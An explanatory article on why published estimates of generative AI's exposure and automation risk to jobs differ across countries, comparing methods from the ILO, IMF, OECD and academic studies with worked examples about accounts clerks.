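# Why the Same AI Capability Puts Different Shares of Jobs at Risk in Different Countries

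## How an AI capability becomes a risk to jobs

Generative AI is software that produces text, code, images or speech. Most people know it through chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, but firms also use agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer. A handful of companies build the leading models and sell them across most of the world, so an accounts office in Nairobi can use much the same system as one in Luxembourg. Yet estimates of the work at risk vary widely between countries. *Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) puts the share of work tasks that could be automated, with or without AI, at 3.3% in South Sudan and 61.6% in China. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) found a much narrower range for AI, with the most exposed of 141 countries 2.6 times as exposed as the least.

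Several things must happen before a model that can check an invoice puts a clerk out of work, and countries can differ at each step. Neither result is therefore a count of jobs that will disappear.

### The tasks of an accounts clerk

An accounts clerk records a firm's transactions and keeps its books in order. A task is a unit of work, such as checking an invoice, and O*NET OnLine's *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks* lists 28 of them for this line of work in the United States. Clerks match order forms with invoices, reconcile bank records and prepare the payroll. They also answer the telephone and take cash to the bank, which no language model can do. An occupation is a set of jobs whose main tasks are very similar, a definition that comes from the ILO's *Resolution Concerning Updating the International Standard Classification of Occupations* (2007). (The ILO, or International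 Labour Organization, is the United Nations agency for work.)

Exposure is the share of tasks or jobs that a technology could do or substantially change. To measure it for generative AI, Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI and Jobs*, asked 1,640 workers in Poland how far AI could automate sample tasks from their own field. Experts revised the answers, and a language model then rated the tasks of every occupation in the international classification, using the revised scores as a guide. Accounting and bookkeeping clerks scored an average of 0.64 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.07 between tasks. That puts them in the highest exposure group, which requires a mean of at least 0.6 and a mean minus one standard deviation of at least 0.5. The clerks' mean minus one standard deviation is 0.57, so few of their tasks can have a low score. Gmyrek and colleagues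 gave every task the same weight because the occupational lists do not record how often workers do each one. A score of 0.64 therefore does not mean that AI could automate 64% of a clerk's hours.

Exposure divides into automation risk, where the technology would mainly replace workers, and augmentation, where it would mainly help them do more or better work. Software that matches invoices to orders and posts them unsupervised automates the task. Software that drafts a query about a missing payment for a clerk to correct and send augments the clerk, who can then look after more accounts. The technology alone does not always determine which happens. Garg and colleagues judged both outcomes plausible for roughly 45% to 55% of exposed tasks, with the result depending on the workers' abilities and how managers organise the work.

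Displacement means jobs or hiring actually lost because a technology does the work. It includes the dismissal of a clerk, as well as vacancies that firms never advertise, which are much harder to see in the statistics.

### The data behind the estimates

Most of the estimates rest on four sources. O*NET is the US Department of Labor's database of the tasks and skills in American occupations. Its staff update it in batches, and version 31.0 included new task ratings for 205 occupations, according to the release notes. ISCO, the international classification of occupations, gives each occupation a code of up to four digits. For example, clerical support workers are group 4, clerks who record numbers or materials are group 43, and accounting and bookkeeping clerks are 4311. PIAAC is a survey of adult skills by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Interviewers tested 160,000 adults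 in 31 countries for the latest round, according to Andreas Schleicher, the OECD's director for education and skills. STEP is the World Bank's counterpart for developing countries, with questions on skills and the tasks people do at work.

*AI and jobs* (Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) notes that the PIAAC and STEP surveys together support exposure estimates for only 53 countries, and that the STEP interviews date from the early 2010s. Many researchers therefore use a fixed score, which gives a task or occupation the same value in every country. The alternative is a country-specific score, which varies with what workers in a country do or with local conditions for automation.

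Coarse occupation codes are another problem. Murugan and colleagues used employment counts at the two-digit level, which puts accounts clerks and warehouse stock clerks together in group 43. The last wave of office computing affected those two occupations very differently.

### From feasible work to lost work

Start with what people work at and which of their tasks AI can do. Suppose a country has only office jobs and other jobs, and that AI could do 50% of the work in the office jobs and 10% of the work in the rest. The feasible share of all work time, *f*, is then a weighted average:

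*f* = (office share × 0.5) + (share of other jobs × 0.1)

Suppose AI can feasibly do 50% of office work and 10% of other work. The feasible share of all work is then 30% in a country with half its workers in offices and 12% in a country with 5% in offices. Murugan and colleagues computed national exposure in this way, but with 40 occupational groups instead of two and with fixed scores from the ILO. If both countries get a better model at the same time, and it raises the feasible share of office work to 70%, the national share rises from 30% to 40% in the first country and from 12% to 13% in the second.

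Whether employers adopt AI also depends on whether it saves them money. The median American bookkeeping clerk earned $24.36 an hour in 2025, according to O*NET OnLine, so a system that saves ten hours a week saves about $244 in wages. Where clerks earn $3 an hour, it saves $30. If the subscription, set-up and error checking cost $100 a week, only the American employer would save money. The ILO's *Workers' exposure to AI* (2026) notes that some tasks can be automated but are not worth automating, because adoption costs are high and wages are low.

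Even where the technology would be profitable, employers still have to adopt it, meaning use it in actual work. Gmyrek and colleagues list lack of electricity, broadband and digital skills among the obstacles, along with reluctance. For example, a bank may not want a machine to make the final decision on a mortgage. In the case of the accounts clerk, adoption depends heavily on whether invoices arrive as structured data or as loose paper receipts.

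The hardest part to foresee is what firms will do with the freed labour. If AI saves a third of clerks' time, a firm with twelve clerks can do without four of them, but a firm with only one will more likely keep her and give her other work, such as chasing late payments. Lower costs can also bring in more work.

An occupation's exposure to a technology does not show how many jobs it will lose. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) compares American accounting clerks with stock and inventory clerks between 1980 and 2018, when computers took over many routine tasks in both occupations. The number of accounting clerks fell by 32%, from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their typical hourly pay, after inflation, rose by 39%, from $13.07 to $18.17. The number of stock clerks rose by 175%, from 538,000 to 1.48 million, while their pay fell by 13%, from $14.30 to $12.43 (percentages from *Beyond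 Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson, 2026).

Autor and Thompson explain the split by the tasks that remained. Software took over accounting clerks' simpler bookkeeping and left them with problem-solving, for which fewer people qualify. It took over stock clerks' more expert tasks and left counting and shelving, which almost anyone could do. Autor and Thompson allow that the number of accounting clerks may instead have fallen because rising productivity meant fewer were needed to meet the demand for accounts work. Under either explanation, the number of routine tasks that a computer can do is a poor guide to how many people an occupation will employ.

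### Two invented countries

The steps make a simple product:

labour cut = *f* × *p* × *a* × *c*

Here *f* is the share of work time that AI could feasibly handle, *p* is the fraction of that time that is profitable to hand to AI, *a* is the fraction of the profitable time for which employers have adopted AI, and *c* is the fraction of the freed labour that employers cut rather than redeploy. The formula is an illustration, not a published model, and all the numbers in the table are invented.

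| | Feasible (*f*) | Profitable (*p*) | Adopted (*a*) | Cut (*c*) | Labour cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 30% | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 2.9% |
| Country B | 12% | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.2% |
| Country A, two years later | 30% | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.15 | 1.4% |
| Country B, two years later | 12% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.7% |

In a workforce of 10 million, the first two rows amount to about 288,000 full-time jobs in A and 22,000 in B. A's exposure is 2.5 times B's, but its labour cut is about 13 times as large. Because the formula is a product, that ratio can be split into factors. Adoption contributes the most, a factor of 4, followed by profitability at 2.7 and feasibility at 2.5. Cuts contribute a factor of 0.5, because employers in B are twice as ready to cut the labour they free.

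The lower rows show how the order can reverse. In B, the price of AI services falls, which doubles the profitable share, and the accounting package that most firms already own gains an AI feature, which raises adoption from 0.1 to 0.4. In A, a new law makes dismissal more expensive, and employers cut half as much of the freed labour as before. B now loses more work than A, although nobody has changed occupation and the models' capabilities are the same. A ranking by exposure would therefore still put A far ahead.

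Two years is a guess, but prices, software defaults and hiring freezes can change within months, while a country's occupational mix, the share of its workers in each occupation, usually shifts over decades. In the United States, for example, the number of accounting clerks took 38 years to fall by a third.

### Where the multiplication goes wrong

Multiplying the shares gives an exact result only if each share is a share of the work that passed the previous step. The adoption rate, for example, must cover only tasks that are both feasible and profitable. National statistics usually give one adoption rate for all firms or all workers instead, and anyone who uses that rate in the formula assumes that AI spreads evenly across jobs.

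Half of Country A's workers are in offices. If adoption is 0.7 in office work and 0.1 elsewhere, the average is 0.4. Multiplying this by the average feasible share, 30%, gives 12% of work time that is both feasible for AI and in workplaces that use it. Calculating the two halves separately gives 18%, because adoption is higher in offices, where AI can do more of the work. If the profitable and cut shares are the same in both halves, the labour cut is 4.3% rather than 2.9%.

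AI adoption appears to be concentrated in the jobs most exposed to it. Across 35 European countries, *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) traces higher national adoption to workers in AI-exposed occupations rather than to a uniform rise across the workforce. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) reports that use of AI at work rises with exposure, and that it grew over the survey period only in the more exposed jobs. In poor countries, Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler found in *Disruption without Dividend?* (2026), workers in the jobs most open to automation usually have an adequate internet connection even where much of the population does not. A low national average for internet access may therefore hide the risk to these jobs by understating how quickly AI reaches them.

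The steps are also correlated across countries. In Murugan and colleagues' data, countries with an exposure score 0.10 higher use Claude twelve times as much per working-age person. Income explains a good part of this, since richer countries have both more office work and more money for software. After controlling for income, internet use and region, Garg and colleagues still found a correlation of 0.40 across 105 countries between their exposure measure and the share of ChatGPT use that is for work. The correlation with total use was considerably weaker. Exposure seems to be a better predictor of what people in a country use AI for than of how much they use it.

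The formula can also overstate the fall in employment, for two reasons. It has no term for the jobs that cheaper output or new tasks create, so it measures gross job losses, not the change in total employment. And an occupation can lose tasks to machines yet employ more people, as the stock clerks example shows, in which case the cut, *c*, is negative rather than between 0 and 1.

Anyone putting published figures into the chain also has to check which factors they already include. The fixed scores that Murugan and colleagues use describe technical potential and leave out local wages and prices, so they belong at *f*. Garg and colleagues count a task as exposed only if technology can take over a meaningful part of it at acceptable quality and cost in the country concerned. Their figure already includes some of *p*, so multiplying it by a profitable share would count the cost of automation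 twice.

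## Why published estimates of exposure disagree

Most published exposure figures give the share of a country's workers whose jobs score above some cut-off. Researchers choose different scoring methods and cut-offs, so figures for two similar countries can differ widely, and figures for the same country often do.

### Building a score

To score an occupation, researchers usually split it into tasks, judge how exposed each task is to a technology, and average the judgements. To count exposed workers, they also set a threshold and include everyone in occupations that score above it.

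Take an accounts clerk with only three tasks, and suppose the scores are 0.9 for matching invoices, 0.8 for reconciling bank records and 0.1 for answering the telephone. With equal weights her average is 0.6. If she spends 30% of her time on invoices, 20% on bank records and 50% on the telephone, a time-weighted average is lower:

score = (0.3 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 0.8) + (0.5 × 0.1) = 0.48

With a threshold of 0.5, she counts as exposed if tasks are weighted equally, but not if they are weighted by time. Gmyrek and colleagues weighted tasks equally, whereas *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) used time shares derived from O*NET's survey of how often workers perform each task.

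Mouchel and colleagues also tested how much exposure estimates depend on which AI model rates the tasks. They had seven freely available models rate 18,796 occupation-task pairs using a rule from Eloundou and colleagues' *GPTs are GPTs* (2023). Under this rule, a task is exposed if AI could at least halve the time it takes without loss of quality. Although all seven models had the same instructions and evidence, their average exposure scores per task ranged from 0.205 to 0.369.

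The estimate also depended on the material given to the models. When they had only descriptions of the task and the occupation, 69.0 million American workers were in occupations with a score above 0.5. The number fell to 39.0 million when the models also had news and research passages, data on working conditions and an instruction to find the part of the task that takes the most time.

How estimates count software that nobody has built yet makes an even bigger difference. In Eloundou and colleagues' scheme, a task scores 1 if a general-purpose chatbot could speed it up enough, 0.5 if that would need extra software, such as a link to the firm's ledger, and 0 if AI could not speed it up enough. The 0.5 is a convention. Using it with the original 2023 ratings, Mouchel and colleagues count 36.2 million American workers in occupations above the threshold. The count falls to 5.5 million if tasks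 that need extra software score 0, and rises to 74.1 million if they score 1.

The exposed share of American workers thus ranges from about 4% to 57%, even though neither the technology nor anyone's job has changed. That range is nearly as wide as the one Garg and colleagues found between South Sudan and China, although they measured the share of tasks, not workers. Mouchel and colleagues regard the choice of weight as a value judgement that no data can settle, since it depends on how much unrealised potential one wants to count as exposure today.

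Such conventions affect the differences between countries' estimates. An occupation might employ 20% of workers in one country and 2% in another. If a higher weight lifts that occupation over the threshold, the gap between the two countries' estimates changes by 18 percentage points.

### The 47% estimate

The dispute over these figures began before generative AI, with *The Future of Employment* (2013), in which Carl Frey and Michael Osborne asked which American jobs machine learning and mobile robots could take over. After a workshop at Oxford University, they and a group of machine-learning researchers labelled 70 occupations by hand. They gave an occupation a 1 if computer-controlled equipment could do all its tasks and a 0 otherwise, and labelled only the occupations they felt most confident about.

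Frey and Osborne then extended the labels to 702 occupations. They took nine variables from O*NET that measure abilities they thought would be hardest for machines to match, such as finger dexterity, originality and negotiation. A statistical classifier learned how these variables related to the 70 labels and gave every occupation a probability of computerisation. To check the classifier, they repeatedly hid half the labels and had it predict them. It scored 0.89 on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. This shows that the experts' judgements followed a consistent pattern, but not that they were right about the future.

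Frey and Osborne classed occupations as high risk if their probability of automation was above 0.7. These occupations accounted for 47% of American employment, with another 19% at medium risk and 33% at low risk. Frey and Osborne thought the high-risk jobs might be automatable within "perhaps a decade or two". They did not estimate whether automation would be profitable or how many new jobs it would create.

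Other researchers soon applied the American scores to European employment data. *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, 2016) lists their estimates of the share of jobs at risk, which are about 35% in Finland, 59% in Germany, and between 45% and more than 60% across Europe, with the highest shares in the south. Each occupation's score is fixed, so a German bookkeeper has the same risk as an American one, and within any one study the estimates differ between countries only because their mix of occupations differs.

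### Scoring each job separately

Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks a 98% probability of computerisation, and retail salespeople 92%. Arntz and colleagues objected that people with the same job title do different work. In the US, only 24% of these clerks and 4% of these salespeople could do their jobs without group work or face-to-face contact.

Arntz and colleagues scored individual jobs using PIAAC, a survey in which workers report what they do. The available data gave occupations only at the two-digit level, so each American worker could match several of Frey and Osborne's scores. They entered each worker once for every possible score and estimated a model of how the scores related to tasks, education, pay and other characteristics. They then gave more weight to the entries whose scores were closest to the model's predictions and re-estimated the model, repeating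 both steps until the weights settled. They applied the final model to workers in 21 OECD countries.

On average, 9% of jobs scored at least 0.7. The share was also 9% in the United States, and across countries it ranged from 6% in South Korea and Estonia to 12% in Germany and Austria. The method still assumes that two workers with the same tasks and characteristics face the same risk wherever they live.

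Part of the fall from 47% to 9% is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose an occupation averages 0.72 and its workers' scores range evenly from 0.50 to 0.94. With a cut-off of 0.70, a researcher who scores the occupation as a whole counts everyone in it. One who scores each job counts only those between 0.70 and 0.94:

(0.94 − 0.70) ÷ (0.94 − 0.50) = 0.24 ÷ 0.44 ≈ 55%

Scoring each job can also raise the count. If the same occupation averages 0.68 in a second country, with scores from 0.46 to 0.90, the whole-occupation method counts nobody there and the job-by-job method counts about 45%. Scoring each job lowers the total when a lot of employment is in occupations that average above the cut-off, as in Frey and Osborne's results.

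In this example, the two countries' averages differ by only 0.04, but scoring the occupation as a whole in each country puts all these workers at high risk in one and none in the other. Scoring each job separately shrinks the gap in the share at high risk to about ten percentage points.

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage (2017), in *Revisiting the Risk of Automation*, tested how much the estimate changes when it allows for differences between workers in the same occupation. With everything else held constant, the estimated share of American jobs at high risk fell from 38% to 9%.

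### Slovakia at 33%, Norway at 6%

Nedelkoska and Quintini (2018), in *Automation, skills use and training*, used the same survey for 32 countries but stayed closer to the Oxford method. Canada's PIAAC sample has four-digit occupation codes, so they could identify Canadian workers in the occupations that the Oxford experts had labelled. They estimated how the labels related to these workers' answers about dexterity, problem-solving, persuasion and similar abilities, then used that relationship to predict the risk for workers in other countries from their answers.

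Suta and colleagues (2018), in a review of the evidence on future employment, report that about 14% of jobs had a probability of automation above 70%. The share ranged from 6% in Norway to 33% in Slovakia. A further 32% had a probability between 50% and 70%, so a cut-off of 50% would have produced a headline figure of 46%, almost the same as Frey and Osborne's.

Slovakia was also in Arntz and colleagues' sample, where no country had more than 12% of jobs at high risk. Both teams used PIAAC data, drew on the Oxford experts' judgements, and set the threshold for high risk at about a 70% chance of automation. Differences between their statistical models account for most of the remaining disagreement. The highest national share was about twice the lowest in Arntz and colleagues' estimates, and more than five times the lowest in the other team's.

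The two teams also disagree about why countries differ. Arntz and colleagues found that industries and occupations explained little of the gap between most countries and the United States. Quintini (2019), presenting the later study in *Automation, skills use and training*, attributes 70% of the differences from Canada to the tasks people do within industries and 30% to the mix of industries. When she grouped workers by occupation instead, differences within and between occupations mattered equally.

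Lorenz, Stephany and Kluge (2023), in *The future of employment revisited*, tested how much the statistical model matters. They asked 35 experts from Austrian companies and machine learning whether algorithms or robots would take over a significant part of the work in about 100 common occupations within ten years. For accounting and bookkeeping clerks, 93% said yes, the highest share for any occupation.

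Lorenz and colleagues then analysed the answers in two ways, using the same experts and the same survey of workers. In one model they kept only the 45 occupations on which at least three quarters of the experts agreed and treated each as a yes or no, which put 45% of Austrian workers at high risk. In the other they scored each occupation from 0 to 1 by the share of experts who said yes, which put 12% at high risk.

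The yes-or-no model pushes predictions towards the extremes because it leaves out the occupations that divided the experts. The model with shares produces mostly middling scores, with few above 0.7. It also predicted held-out data slightly better, with a correlation of 0.68 against a little over 0.6. Lorenz and colleagues consider the low figure more plausible. When they kept this model but assigned everyone in an occupation the same typical tasks, the high-risk share was 20%.

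In Austria, differences between workers in the same occupation account for a fall of 8 percentage points, while the choice of model accounts for a fall of 33. For the United States, Arntz and colleagues attribute a fall of 29 points to such differences. Yes-or-no labels do not always lead to a high figure, since Nedelkoska and Quintini began with them and put only 10% of American jobs at high risk. The evidence supports a figure well below 47% for the technology of that period, but researchers do not agree on how much of the 47% came from ignoring differences between jobs.

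### What replaced the early measures

Frey and Osborne thought machines were unlikely to take over highly creative occupations in the coming decades. Language models now write, analyse and program, and the ILO notes that experts at the time underestimated what generative AI would be able to do. The old scores are therefore a poor guide to exposure today, however one counts the jobs.

The newer measures give high scores to different workers than the older ones do. Frey and Osborne's scores have a correlation of −0.56 with wages across occupations, so their high-risk jobs are mostly badly paid. The correlation is +0.42 for Eloundou and colleagues' scores and +0.54 for an index by Felten, Raj and Seamans. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared these and several other measures, and found that the AI-specific ones agree in giving higher scores to high-wage jobs.

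This change also tends to reverse the ranking of countries. Norway had the lowest risk in Nedelkoska and Quintini's study, in which routine factory and farm work scored high, but most rankings for generative AI put rich countries with large office workforces near the top. The two kinds of study assess different technologies, so the reversal doesn't show that the danger has moved from Slovakia to Norway.

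The OECD has also stopped using the Oxford labels. Lassebie and Quintini (2022), in *What skills and abilities can automation technologies replicate*, asked AI researchers about roughly 100 skills and abilities. More recently, *The OECD AI exposure measure* compares what AI can do in nine cognitive, social and physical domains with what each occupation requires. A small gap means high potential exposure over the next five to ten years. The most exposed occupations by this measure involve routine information processing and administration, so the accounts clerk again ranks near the top.

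Researchers at the European Commission measure exposure with test results instead of opinions. *Revisiting the occupational impact of AI in the generative AI era* (2026) links 352 AI benchmarks to 14 cognitive abilities, 108 work tasks and 127 occupations, and follows exposure in Europe from 2008 to 2024. Its scores can change as AI improves. Cohere (2026), an AI company, criticises static scores because they describe particular systems at a particular moment. Economists were still using Eloundou and colleagues' static 2023 ratings in employment studies in 2026, as Mouchel and colleagues point out.

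### The IMF's 40% and 60%

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) published the most widely quoted global figures. *Gen-AI* (Cazzaniga et al., 2024) estimates that about 40% of jobs worldwide are highly exposed to AI. The share is 60% in advanced economies and 26% in low-income countries.

The index by Felten, Raj and Seamans measures exposure through abilities instead of tasks. Online workers judged how closely applications of AI, such as image recognition and language modelling, relate to human abilities, such as oral comprehension and arm-hand steadiness. O*NET records how important each ability is in each occupation. The exposure score combines the two to measure how much AI's applications overlap with the abilities a job requires.

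We cannot tell from overlap whether AI will replace the worker or help her. A judge and an accounts clerk both read documents closely and reason about them, so both have high exposure. But few societies would let AI sentence someone unsupervised, whereas many firms would let it post an invoice.

Pizzinelli and colleagues at the IMF proposed an adjustment for this in 2023. They gave each occupation a complementarity score based on working conditions and how much training the job needs. Face-to-face communication, responsibility for other people and serious consequences from errors all raise the score. They then multiply exposure by a factor that shrinks as complementarity rises, so the judge's exposure falls further than the clerk's.

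Cazzaniga and colleagues used the complementarity score to sort the exposed jobs. Of the 60% in advanced economies, AI is more likely to help in 27 percentage points and to replace labour in 33. In low-income countries, the 26% splits into 8 and 18. The headline figure includes both groups because the IMF wanted to know whose work AI would change, and help from AI can also change wages and productivity. If only the jobs in which AI is more likely to replace labour are counted, the share in advanced economies is 1.8 times the share in low-income countries, rather than 2.3 times.

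The complementarity score is a forecast based on the assumption that responsibility and personal contact will keep people in their jobs. It includes no data on whether AI has helped workers in those jobs. If hospitals or courts became willing to leave decisions to AI, many jobs now rated high in complementarity would belong in the low group.

The IMF also uses a relative threshold, counting an occupation as highly exposed if its score is above the median for all occupations. Half of all occupations are therefore highly exposed however capable AI becomes. The 60% means that workers in advanced economies are concentrated in that half, but it doesn't measure how much of their work AI can do.

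The choice between scoring abilities and scoring tasks seems to affect how many workers are exposed more than which workers are exposed. *Exposure to generative artificial intelligence in the European labour market* (Nurski and Ruer, 2024) applied an index of each kind to the same European labour force survey. Women, younger workers and the highly educated had the more exposed jobs under both indices.

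### The ILO's four gradients

NASK, a Polish state research institute, worked with the ILO on the 2025 index in which accounts clerks score 0.64. Unlike other indices, it uses both the mean of an occupation's task scores and their spread, measured by the standard deviation.

Two occupations can both have a mean task score of 0.62 but fall into different exposure groups. In one, the standard deviation is 0.07, so nearly all tasks score fairly high. In the other, it is 0.20, so AI could do some tasks almost entirely and others hardly at all, and a person has to stay. The mean minus one standard deviation is 0.55 for the first occupation and 0.42 for the second, so only the first reaches the 0.5 needed for the highest exposure group.

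Gmyrek and colleagues sort the exposed occupations into four such groups, or gradients. In gradient 1, average exposure is low, but a few tasks score high. Average exposure rises through gradients 2 and 3, where it still varies a good deal between tasks. Gradient 4, which includes the accounts clerks, has high exposure and little variation between tasks. Occupations below gradient 1 have minimal exposure or none.

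About 25% of the world's workers are in one of the four gradients, but only 3.3% are in gradient 4. A newspaper could print either number as the share of jobs exposed to generative AI. The 25% figure covers jobs in which AI could change some of the work, while the 3.3% figure is closer to a measure of automation risk.

This index measures variation between the tasks within an occupation. It contains no information on whether two clerks do the same tasks, which was Arntz and colleagues' concern, so it gives an occupation the same score in every country.

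### The main estimates compared

The table sets out the choices behind the best-known figures. For the country-specific measures it gives only the outline.

| Estimate | Result | Technology | What gets a score | Threshold | Includes augmentation? | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | 47% of US jobs | Machine learning and mobile robots | Occupation | Probability above 0.7 | No | US only; fixed when applied elsewhere |
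| Arntz and colleagues | 9% on average, 21 countries | Same | Individual job | At least 0.7 | No | Country-specific |
| Nedelkoska and Quintini | 14%, 32 countries | Same | Individual job | Above 0.7 | No | Country-specific |
| IMF | 40% of jobs worldwide, 60% in advanced economies | AI in general | Occupation, by abilities | Above the median occupation | Yes | Fixed |
| Gmyrek and colleagues | 25% of workers worldwide; 3.3% in gradient 4 | Generative AI | Tasks, grouped by occupation | Mean and spread of task scores | Yes, mostly below gradient 4 | Fixed |
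| Eloundou and colleagues, recalculated by Mouchel and colleagues | 4% to 57% of US workers | Language models, with or without extra software | Tasks, averaged by occupation | Above 0.5 | Yes | US only |
| Murugan and colleagues | Most exposed country 2.6 times the least | Generative AI | Occupational group | None; national average | Yes | Fixed |
| Lewandowski, Madon and Park (2025), in *Workers AI exposure across development* | Scores for 108 countries | AI in general | Workers' tasks | None; average score | Yes | Country-specific |
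| Garg and colleagues | 3.3% to 61.6% of tasks | Automation with or without AI | Task | Acceptable quality and cost in the country | Yes, where both outcomes are plausible | Country-specific |

Many of the estimates in the table differ because they measure different things. The IMF's 60% and Nedelkoska and Quintini's 14% can both be right, because one covers all jobs that modern AI might change and the other covers jobs that an earlier generation of machines might take over. The ILO's two figures come from the same scores. The range from 4% to 57% depends on whether "exposed" means exposed to a chatbot as it is or to one connected to all the software it might need.

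It is less clear whether the IMF and ILO estimates conflict. Their worldwide figures of 40% and 25% refer to different technologies and use different thresholds, so the gap between them does not prove that either is wrong. But the IMF's analysis of abilities and the ILO's analysis of tasks are both ways to estimate what AI can do, so they do conflict when an occupation scores high on one and low on the other.

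The estimates for Slovakia can't both be right. Arntz and colleagues and Nedelkoska and Quintini used the same survey to answer nearly the same question, but Arntz and colleagues put at most 12% of the country's jobs at high risk, while Nedelkoska and Quintini put 33% there. Frey and Osborne also disagreed with later researchers about creative work, and advances in the technology have since shown that Frey and Osborne were wrong.

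The most important dispute for comparisons between countries is whether an occupation should have the same exposure score everywhere. The IMF and the ILO treat an accounts clerk in Kenya as exactly as exposed as one in Luxembourg, while Lewandowski and colleagues and Garg and colleagues do not. Because the IMF and ILO scores are fixed, every difference between countries in their figures comes from the jobs people hold. If fixed scores are wrong, those figures misstate exposure most where the work done under a job title differs most from the work used to set the scores.

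## How industries and occupations differ between countries

If each occupation has the same exposure score in every country, a country's exposure depends only on the share of its workers who are clerks, shop workers, farmers and so on. The national figure is the sum of each occupation's share of employment multiplied by its score.

### Three occupations in two countries

The table applies this to a rich country and a poor country, each with only three occupations. The numbers are made up, but the order of the scores follows the ILO's index, in which clerks score high and farmers low.

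| | Score | Share, rich country | Adds | Share, poor country | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 0.6 | 50% | 0.30 | 10% | 0.06 |
| Shop workers | 0.3 | 40% | 0.12 | 40% | 0.12 |
| Farmers | 0.1 | 10% | 0.01 | 50% | 0.05 |
| National exposure | | | 0.43 | | 0.23 |

Shop workers add 0.12 in both countries, so they don't contribute to the 0.20 gap. The gap arises because the share of workers who are clerks is 40 percentage points higher in the rich country, while the share who are farmers is 40 points higher in the poor one. A clerk scores 0.5 more than a farmer, so the difference is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20.

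If AI mainly replaced the clerks and mainly helped the shop workers, automation would put 50% of jobs at risk in the rich country and 10% in the poor one. In both countries, 40% of jobs could benefit from augmentation.

The gap also depends on which tasks machines become able to do next. A shopping assistant that raised the shop workers' score by 0.2 would add 0.08 to each country's score and leave the gap unchanged. Cheap farm robots that raised the farmers' score by 0.2 would add 0.02 in the rich country and 0.10 in the poor one, cutting the gap to 0.12.

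### Why clerical work drives the gap

Real labour markets follow much the same pattern as the table. In *Disruption without Dividend?*, Gmyrek and colleagues applied the ILO's 2025 index to 135 countries that together have about two-thirds of the world's workers. They found that about 32% of employment is exposed to generative AI in high-income countries, compared with about 15% in low-income ones. The share is 30% or more in the United States and France, and 10% or less in Ethiopia and Zimbabwe.

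For 50 of the countries, the team had surveys of individual workers, many with four-digit occupation codes. For most of the others, they had only counts of workers in broad groups, such as group 43, which combines accounts clerks and stock clerks. They filled in the missing detail from a "donor", a country with better data and a similar occupational mix, income, population, region and level of internet use. If group 43 is mostly accounts clerks in the donor country but mostly stock clerks in the other, the borrowed score will be wrong.

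The estimates for poor countries are therefore less precise than they look. An earlier ILO calculation with the same index gave 34% for high-income countries and 11% for low-income ones, a ratio of three to one instead of two to one. China is missing from the 135 countries, so the sample covers less than a third of employment in the upper-middle-income group.

The split between the index's four gradients is more informative than the total. Worldwide, about 17% of jobs are in gradients 1 and 2, where AI would mainly help the worker, and about 8% are in gradients 3 and 4, which Gmyrek and colleagues treat as at risk of automation. The 3.3% often quoted from the 2025 index covers gradient 4 alone. Rich and poor countries differ much more in gradients 3 and 4 than in gradients 1 and 2.

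Clerical support workers, and to a lesser extent professionals, have the highest exposure, and both groups make up a larger share of the workforce in rich countries. The lower exposure gradients include jobs that every country needs. Shop sales assistants are 6.7% of workers in Poland and 5.1% in Guinea-Bissau, and drivers of cars, taxis and vans are 1.6% in Poland and 1.4% in Guinea-Bissau. Like the shop workers in the table, these occupations account for little of the difference in exposure between countries.

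The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) estimates that generative AI puts 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation, compared with 14.2% in high-income countries. AI could raise productivity in a further 16.2% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries and 18.7% in high-income countries, according to a World Bank press release (2026). The share of jobs at risk is therefore 3.2 times as high in high-income countries, but the share that AI could make more productive is only 1.2 times as high.

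The World Bank adapted these figures for 137 countries from the study that the ILO's figures come from, so they don't independently confirm them. If the index overstates how much of a clerk's work AI can do, both sets of figures are too high.

On these estimates, most of the jobs at risk of automation are in developing countries, even though any one worker there is less likely to have one. High-income countries have fewer than a fifth of the world's workers, or at most 200 out of every 1,000. If 14.2% of those 200 have jobs at risk, that is about 28 workers, compared with 36 of the other 800 at a rate of 4.5%.

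### Women, younger workers and shopkeepers

Women do a large share of the world's clerical work, so they hold more of the jobs at risk. Gmyrek and colleagues broke down their results by sex and sector for 49 countries, again excluding China. In high-income countries, 17% of women and 11% of men have jobs in gradients 3 and 4, compared with 10% and 6% in upper-middle-income countries. In low-income countries, where few people work in offices, the share is below 3% for both sexes.

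Differences in schooling or in the industries where women work could explain part of this gap. To check, the team compared 1.38 million workers, controlling for age, education, sector and whether they lived in a town. A woman's odds of having a job at risk of automation, rather than one with little or no exposure, were still about 2.4 times a man's. For jobs that AI would mainly help with, her odds were only 1.2 times his. This suggests that women do more of the clerical work, such as handling invoices, even within the same industry.

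Younger workers are also more exposed in some countries. In upper-middle-income countries, about 10.4% of workers aged 16 to 35 have jobs at risk of automation, compared with 4.3% of those aged 56 to 65. A likely reason is that office work has grown within a generation, so older workers more often have jobs on farms, in factories or in small shops.

The spread of exposure across industries also differs between countries. In high-income countries, it reaches 41% of jobs in finance and business services, 41% in transport and communications (which includes information services) and 32% in commerce. In low-income countries, commerce has more exposed jobs than any other sector, mostly in gradients 1 and 2, where AI would more likely help workers than replace them. Agriculture in these countries has hardly any exposed jobs.

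In low-income and lower-middle-income countries, more than half of workers are self-employed and nearly 90% work in businesses with fewer than ten people, according to the World Bank. A self-employed shopkeeper who saves an hour a day by automating her stock-taking on her phone can't be made redundant, though she could lose customers to a better-equipped competitor.

### Office jobs that may never appear

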